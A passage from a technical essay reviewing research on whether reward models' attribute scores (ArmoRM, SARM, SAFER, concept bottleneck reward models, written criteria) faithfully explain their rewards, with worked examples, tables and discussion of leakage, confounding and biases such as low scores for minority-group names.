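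The signs of the weights are sensible, but two of the labels are doubtful. Chatbots end all sorts of answers with an offer of further help, which has nothing to do with ethics. Advice on lying low may be suspicious, but it isn't derogatory. GPT-4o nonetheless reported no clear deviations from either pattern. If the "ethical considerations" feature also responds to polite closing lines, then SARM gives extra reward for politeness through a feature labeled as ethics.

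Zhang and colleagues also took the feature most associated with safe responses in one dataset, multiplied its weight by a constant and scored the responses in another dataset, RewardBench 2. Rewards for the preferred answers to safety prompts rose clearly, while rewards for everything else, including the rejected answers to the same prompts, hardly changed. A new weight can only affect responses that activate the feature, so this shows that the feature is fairly specific to safe answers, whereas there is no such evidence for ArmoRM's safety score.

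Using unnamed features did not make the reward model less accurate. The largest version of SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model and 66.5 for ArmoRM.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used an autoencoder to study a reward model rather than to build one. They trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs about safety, then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on each model's activations. If h⁺ is a feature's total activity on the preferred responses, h⁻ is its total on the rejected ones and C is a constant that stops rare features from getting extreme scores, the feature's contrast score is

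s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

GPT-4o then took the features with the largest positive or negative scores and rated their relevance to safety from 1 to 5. The team kept the 32 that got a 5.

Unlike many projects that use AI-written labels, this one compared its labels with human judgement. People and GPT-4o both rated 500 randomly chosen features on whether they concern safety. The two ratings matched for more than 80% of the features and never differed by more than 2 points. This agreement supports GPT-4o's safety ratings but doesn't test its descriptions of what each feature detects.

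GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. But the feature's contrast score is +0.59, so by the formula it was more active in the preferred, safer responses. It probably responds to any discussion of such harm, including refusals that explain what is wrong with a request. Someone who trusted GPT-4o's description would conclude that the model rewards harmful content.

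As a group, the 32 features passed a much harder test. Shi and colleagues used them to find the training pairs most informative about safety, swapped the preferred and rejected labels on those pairs, and trained a new reward model. If the features concern safety, the new model should get worse at safety and little else. The table shows RewardBench accuracy for the 1-billion-parameter model with 5% of the labels swapped.

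| How the team picked the pairs | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No swaps | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| By the reward model's own scores | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| By the 32 safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Removing the 4% of pairs that scored lowest on the safety features raised safety accuracy to 94.2, while removing 4% at random left it at 93.0. This is strong evidence that the label "safety" fits the features as a group, though not that any single feature's description is accurate. Developers could run the same experiment on a named head by swapping the labels of the pairs on which ArmoRM's safety score differs most, then checking whether a model trained on the altered data gets worse only at safety.

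### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each of ten reward models score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They did not examine the models' internals. Tokens are the words and word fragments a language model builds text from. The Llama 3 models have about 128,000 of them and the Gemma models about 256,000.

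ArmoRM was one of the ten. Its highest-scoring answers were "LOVE", "Love", "Happiness" and "LIFE". Its 20 lowest-scoring tokens were mostly words for violence and bigotry, such as "terrorism" and "racism", but also included "Democrats" and "Republicans".

A human rater might well mark down a political party as a divisive answer. That would explain why "Democrats" scores below "Love", but not why it scores below almost all of the vocabulary's code fragments and stray punctuation, which don't answer the question. ArmoRM has no attribute for mentioning politics, so its breakdown would have to divide the penalty for party names among its 19 named scores, under headings such as safety or honesty. Christian and colleagues ranked tokens only by total score. Repeating the search for each head would show which heads penalise party names.

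Two other patterns appeared across many of the models:

- **Common words scored higher.** This could have happened because pleasant words are common, so Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive each word was. The effect remained statistically significant in five of the ten models. When the question asked for the *worst* thing ever, it remained in eight.
- **Names of minority groups scored very low.** One model ranked "homosexuals" second from last. The researchers suspect that such words often appear in rejected responses in the training data, so models learn to penalise the words themselves.

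The team compared the models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two Wikipedia topics they rank higher. The website had collected 1.8 million choices from 12,515 users on about 7,500 topics. "Black people" ranked about 203rd among these users but 6,591st on average among the models. "Universe" ranked first among people and 320th among the models. ArmoRM's top choice was "Gödel, Escher, Bach", a 1979 book about logic and minds. The website's visitors are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models did not. These differences could explain moderate disagreement, but they make it much harder to explain the drop of more than 6,000 places for "Black people".

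One-word replies to an odd question are far from normal chatbot use, and the low scores might matter less in full sentences. Christian and colleagues began testing longer replies with a search that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the reward. For one 2-billion-parameter model, the search found ungrammatical strings that scored more than twice as high as the best single word, though the question was slightly different.

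The rankings also depended on which pretrained language model a reward model started from, even after the researchers accounted for its performance on RewardBench. They concluded that reward models inherit biases from their starting models. A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), repeated the token search and added controlled training experiments. Inherited biases are a particular problem for attribute scores because every head uses the same backbone. A preference that predates the ratings could affect the helpfulness, honesty and coherence scores together, and the breakdown would not show where it came from.

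## Can a reward model be built so that its attribute scores are faithful?

An attribute breakdown can be unfaithful for four main reasons. Raters' errors may be correlated across attributes, a head's score may carry information about things other than its attribute, the data may not determine the weights, and the list of attributes may omit something that affects preferences. Researchers have proposed remedies for all four, but each leaves some of the problems unsolved, and a few create new ones.

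### The Concept Bottleneck Reward Model

Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, designed a reward model with ArmoRM's weaknesses in mind. They object that several of ArmoRM's attributes repeat each other, that its ratings cover the datasets unevenly, that its backbone had already been trained on the same preference data, and that its developers never tested the attribute scores separately.

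Their Concept Bottleneck Reward Model (CB-RM) keeps ArmoRM's basic structure, with one small network for the attribute scores and another for the weights. The ten attributes are helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. The scoring network outputs a mean and a variance for each attribute, so it also estimates how uncertain each score is. Both networks train together on preferences and attribute ratings, which count equally.

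GPT-4o read a prompt and two responses from UltraFeedback and compared the responses on each attribute, giving a rating from 0 (the first is clearly better) to 1 (the second is clearly better). Using comparisons takes little away from the explanation, because contributions depend only on differences between scores.

Ten ratings for every pair would be expensive, so CB-RM buys ratings 320 at a time and picks the ones likely to teach it most. It measures this by expected information gain:

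gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction)

H is the entropy, and the averages run over many versions of the model that fit the data so far. Suppose half the versions give a 90% chance that A is more coherent than B, and the other half give 10%. The average prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each version's own prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits. A rating would help settle the disagreement, so the gain is 0.53 bits. If every version gave 50%, the gain would be zero, because the versions already agree that the comparison is a toss-up. (Laguna and colleagues print the two terms in the opposite order, which would select the least informative ratings, so this is presumably a misprint.)

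This rule brought the heads into agreement with GPT-4o faster than choosing ratings at random did. Choosing the ratings with the largest variance made little difference. Preference accuracy was about the same whichever ratings the model chose, another sign that accuracy on the total score reveals little about the heads. Laguna and colleagues present these results only as curves and don't compare CB-RM with ArmoRM, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

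CB-RM avoids some of the faults found in ArmoRM. All ten of its attributes have ratings from the same data, and its attribute scores were tested as well as its total score. But correctness, truthfulness and honesty still overlap, and attribute accuracy alone can't rule out leakage.

The ratings are a bigger weakness. They all come from one AI judge, which apparently rated the ten attributes in a single request, so any halo effect in its judgements passes into every head. Laguna and colleagues then calculated the preferences as a linear combination of the same ten ratings, so the preferences aren't independent evidence. They also can't depend on anything outside the list, so the experiment can't show whether ten attributes are enough to explain what people prefer. The team knew the true weights, so they could have checked the learned weights against them, which is rarely possible, but they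 don't report whether the two matched.

The team chose Llama 2 as the backbone because Meta released it before UltraFeedback existed, so it hadn't seen the data. They then repeated the experiment with Llama 3, which had probably seen the dataset during its initial training. Llama 3's features already correlated strongly with the attribute ratings, and adding more ratings hardly improved the heads. Laguna and colleagues suspect that the answers had leaked into the backbone, which would be a problem for ArmoRM too, since its backbone is a version of Llama 3. But Llama 3 is also a stronger model and might recognise a helpful answer without having seen the dataset, so comparing these two backbones can't show which explanation is right.

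### What it costs to limit leakage

Research on concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts before the final answer, suggests three main ways to control leakage. The first is to train the final step on true concept values, so that it never learns to use extra information in the predicted ones. For a reward model, this would mean fitting the weights to preferences using people's attribute ratings, then applying those weights to the heads' scores. *Concept Bottleneck Models* compares this approach, called independent training, with the alternatives on knee X-rays and bird photographs.

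| Training | Typical error in arthritis grade (0 to 3) | Bird species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (final step learns from true concepts) | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential (final step learns from predicted concepts) | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint (both steps learn together) | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Independent training lost almost no accuracy on the X-rays. On the bird photographs, it made about 4 more errors per 100 than joint training and 6.5 more than a model without concepts. It also doesn't stop heads from picking up overall quality while they learn to match their ratings.

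The second choice is to pass on hard scores, each rounded to a value a rater could have given. Parisini and colleagues say that independent training with hard scores rules out leakage by definition, because no fractions remain to carry extra information. But if a coherence head gives a 4 instead of a 3 because the answer is correct, the rounded score still carries information about correctness. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) notes that hard concepts can also leak when they are irrelevant to the task, and that hard models are usually less accurate.

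Rounding would be particularly crude in a reward model. In the first invented comparison, A's scores of 3.6, 3.5 and 3.8 would all become 4, while B's would become 3, 3 and 4, so A's lead would grow from 0.51 to 0.80. If A had scored 3.4 on helpfulness and 3.3 on correctness, its lead would have been 0.35 before rounding and zero after.

The third choice is to add an unnamed channel, a score that can carry whatever the named attributes leave out. This may be necessary, since Espinosa Zarlenga found that independently trained models lost the most accuracy as concepts were removed from the list. In a reward model, the breakdown would have a row labelled "other". If that row decided a preference, a reader would at least know that the named attributes didn't explain it.

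But the unnamed channel may also contain information about the named attributes, so someone who corrected the helpfulness score couldn't be sure that "other" no longer reflected the old one. The 2020 bottleneck paper suggested training the channel against an adversary to prevent this. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes CB-LLM, a language model trained this way. An adversary tries to recover the named concepts from the unnamed channel, and the channel learns to prevent this.

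### Replacing a score with a trusted rating

Researchers can test a bottleneck model's explanation directly by replacing a predicted concept with its true value and checking whether the final answer improves. In the X-ray study, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Correcting all ten helped the independently trained model most, but slightly increased the error of a joint model trained with too much emphasis on predicting the grade. This suggests that the joint model's concepts no longer matched their names.

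To run the same test on a reward model, a developer would need response pairs with known preferences, and attribute ratings from annotators who did not supply the training data. For one attribute at a time, the developer would replace the head's scores for both responses with the annotators' ratings, rescaled to match, and check whether the total score picked the preferred response more often.

The invented leaky heads from earlier show how attribute scores can fail to be faithful. Suppose the overall reward is the average of helpfulness and coherence, and people prefer A because its overall quality is higher. The heads score A at 3.2 for helpfulness and 2.8 for coherence, and B at 2.4 and 2.6, so A correctly wins by 0.5. Human raters, however, give A a 2 for coherence and B a 3. Replacing the head's coherence scores with theirs makes B win by 0.1, so the model had picked the right answer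 only because its coherence head wasn't measuring coherence.

*Measuring What Matters* found the same pattern in a controlled setting. The task was to sort cartoon robots into two types by their body parts, using a rule the researchers had written. A model without concepts got 88% right. The table shows a standard bottleneck model with several lists of concepts.

| Concepts | Accuracy before correction | After correcting every concept |
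|---|---|---|
| The ones in the true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| The ones people would list from a sample of robots | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The same list, labelled by an AI model | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| A list written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |

With AI-labelled concepts, substituting the true values made the model much less accurate. Replacing each predicted probability with the model's own yes-or-no answer lowered accuracy by a similar amount, even though it changed no concept's meaning. The model had therefore relied on the exact probabilities, not just the concepts. Any developer can run this second check on a reward model without new ratings by rounding its attribute scores and measuring how much preference accuracy falls.

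The second row shows that correction can't make up for a missing attribute. The list covered only the six foot shapes in the training sample, but 40% of the test robots had other foot shapes. Even with every concept corrected, the model got 77% of those robots right, compared with 92% of the rest.

Results also depend on who makes the corrections. A simulated expert and a language model each got about 80% of the concepts right. The expert's corrections produced 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would bring, but the language model's produced only 11%, because it made most of its errors on the concept that needed correcting most often.

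This is a bigger problem for text than for robots, whose feet have a definite shape. *CraftAlign* (2026), which revises AI-written stories, points out that open-ended writing has no unique set of correct attribute values. A drop in accuracy after "correcting" coherence might therefore come from noisy ratings. The drop would be more convincing if it also appeared with ratings from several independent annotators.

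### When the prompt determines what raters judge

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, trace another failure to the way developers collect data. The preference dataset HH-RLHF has two parts. In one, people asked for help and judged which response was more helpful. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful responses and judged which was less harmful. A harmlessness head is therefore trained only on provocative prompts. Because the type of prompt and the rater's objective vary together (they are confounded), the model can't learn which of them explains a judgement.

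To measure the effect of this confounding, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version of the dataset with added synthetic labels, so that every pair had a judgement for both objectives. They built six training sets of 30,000 pairs. The prompt matched the objective half the time in the least confounded set, as it would by chance, and every time in the most confounded set, as in the original data.

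They compared three models, all using fixed Llama 3 features. The base model receives the objective as an extra input. The multi-head model computes one shared representation of the text and passes it to a separate head for each objective. The adversarial model adds a network that tries to guess the objective from the shared representation. Training minimizes

preference loss − λ · (guesser's loss)

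with respect to the main model, while the guesser tries to reduce its own loss. The main model therefore gains by making the guesser fail, which encourages it to discard features that only identify the type of prompt. The number λ sets how much this matters.

The table shows accuracy on pairs where the objective did *not* match the prompt type, such as judging the harmlessness of answers to ordinary questions. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

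| Training prompts that match the objective | Base | Multi-head | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 |
| 80% | 56.7 | 58.6 | 61.3 |
| 90% | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 |
| 100% | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 |

Separate heads and the adversary both helped when some mismatched pairs were available, though the adversary gained at most 2.7 points over the multi-head model. With complete confounding, both did slightly worse than the base model, and no model did much better than guessing. The adversarial model still scored 68.4% on matching pairs, so an ordinary test set would not have revealed the problem.

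Much of ArmoRM's training resembles the last row. Its safety head, for example, learned only from BeaverTails. The experiment used preferences instead of ratings, so its figures don't apply to ArmoRM, but there is good reason to distrust the safety head's scores for recipes. Rating every attribute on the same responses, as CB-RM does, removes this confounding without an adversary.

The adversary can also remove too much information from the representation. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that the type of prompt changes what makes a good response, since a summary should be more concise than a story. A representation that completely hides the type of prompt would make this dependence harder to learn.

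A successor, CausalRM, uses an adversary for a different purpose. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes how it splits the representation into "causal" factors, which determine the reward, and "non-causal" factors, which shouldn't affect it. The adversary discourages the non-causal factors from predicting the reward. But if longer answers usually won in the training data, length predicts the reward too, and the adversary alone would push it into the causal part. As with "helpfulness", it takes outside evidence to show that the "causal" and "non-causal" factors match their names.

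Another experiment by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar shows why undetermined weights need better data. They used UltraFeedback's ratings to define a reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction following, and trained single-score models on the resulting preferences. They then tested the models on pairs where one response was rated higher on truthfulness and the other on instruction following. Accuracy on these pairs was 64.5% when the two attributes were uncorrelated in training. It fell to 59.7% at a correlation of 0.6, close to the 0.63 found in the full dataset, and to 57.8% at 0.9. On pairs like those in training, accuracy stayed between 67.6% and 69.3%.

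These conflicting pairs are the ones that can reveal the weights. If the differences between two responses follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of pairs in conflict is

1/2 − arcsin(ρ) / π

This is 50% at a correlation of 0, 28% at 0.63 and 11% at 0.943, the correlation between HelpSteer2's helpfulness and correctness ratings. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore recommend generating pairs that differ in a single attribute and asking people to explain their choices, instead of relying on architectural changes. Such pairs would help with undetermined weights and leakage, but not with errors all raters share.

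### Forcing scores to be independent

Developers could remove the overlap between attribute scores by making them all uncorrelated, as ArmoRM's verbosity correction does for one attribute. But the scores would then be inaccurate when two attributes really are related.

Suppose a developer removes everything from the helpfulness score that correctness predicts, using HelpSteer2's correlation. Both ratings have a standard deviation of 1.27, so the new score is

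helpfulness − 0.943·correctness

The new helpfulness score has no correlation with correctness, but it keeps only 11% of the variation in helpfulness and has a correlation of 0.33 with the original score. In the oven example, the wrong temperature lowered people's ratings by 1.5 points for helpfulness and 2 for correctness. The new helpfulness score would rise by 0.39, so the breakdown would imply that the wrong temperature made the answer more helpful.

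Independence doesn't even guarantee that each score measures only one attribute. If helpfulness and correctness were unrelated and varied equally, their sum and difference would also be uncorrelated, yet each would mix both attributes. Mahinpei and colleagues examined a type of classifier that encourages its concepts to be uncorrelated and found that individual concept outputs still contained information about several concepts.

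*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) leaves the scores alone and reduces the weights of correlated ones instead. It multiplies each weight by

1 / (1 + sum of the absolute correlations with the other scores)

This makes sense when several format checkers detect the same mistake. But if helpfulness and correctness correlated at 0.943 and neither correlated with a formatting score, the factors would be 0.51, 0.51 and 1, so the weight on formatting would nearly double relative to the weight on correctness. The absolute value also penalizes scores that move in opposite directions, such as helpfulness and safety on dangerous requests, although neither makes the other redundant.

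A better target for the correlation between heads would be the correlation between the ratings after correcting for random errors, which was roughly 0.6 for helpfulness and coherence in HelpSteer2. Forcing the correlation between heads to 0 removes a real relationship between the attributes.

### Written criteria with adjustable weights

Gaebler and colleagues use written criteria instead of heads in their reward. They wrote each criterion to cover one behaviour, with a higher score always meaning more of it. For example, overly harsh and overly soft feedback are separate criteria instead of opposite ends of one scale.

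They also tested whether the weights do what their names imply. They changed weights, used the modified reward to pick the best of a fixed set of responses to each prompt, and trained three language models on the chosen responses. Increasing the weight on conservative arguments and reducing the weight on liberal ones moved all three models' answers politically to the right, even on topics left out of training. Increasing the weight on helpfulness made answers to risky requests both more helpful and more harmful, as one would expect. Changing the political weights had little effect on harmfulness, but increasing the helpfulness weight moved some models' answers towards more liberal positions. This is good evidence that a few of the 89 weights work as named. Reinforcement learning could give different results because it would exploit any flaw in the scores more strongly.

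Leaving out a criterion can occasionally help. Gaebler and colleagues included a criterion for treating people differently because of gender, but none for which gender benefits, so the reward can penalize discrimination but can't easily favour stereotypes. When they added gender bias to the preference data for job recommendations, chatbots trained with ordinary reward models made increasingly stereotyped recommendations, while those trained with the written criteria changed little.

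More often, a missing criterion is a risk, because training can push a chatbot towards behaviour that no score tracks. Fixing the signs of the weights in advance has risks too. Gaebler and colleagues got similar results with and without a rule that barred negative weights for desirable behaviours and positive weights for undesirable ones. In the robot experiment, though, a plausible but wrong constraint of this kind made the model more accurate before any corrections but removed most of the benefit of correcting it.

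Written criteria also do little to correct errors shared by the scores and the preferences. In Gaebler and colleagues' experiments, the same language model both scored the responses on each criterion and supplied the preferences by ranking them. The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive with Google's Gemma as the judge, near zero with Alibaba's Qwen and negative with OpenAI's GPT-OSS, so the weights depend partly on the judge. Having people rank the responses while a model scores the criteria would show which weights reflect human preferences.
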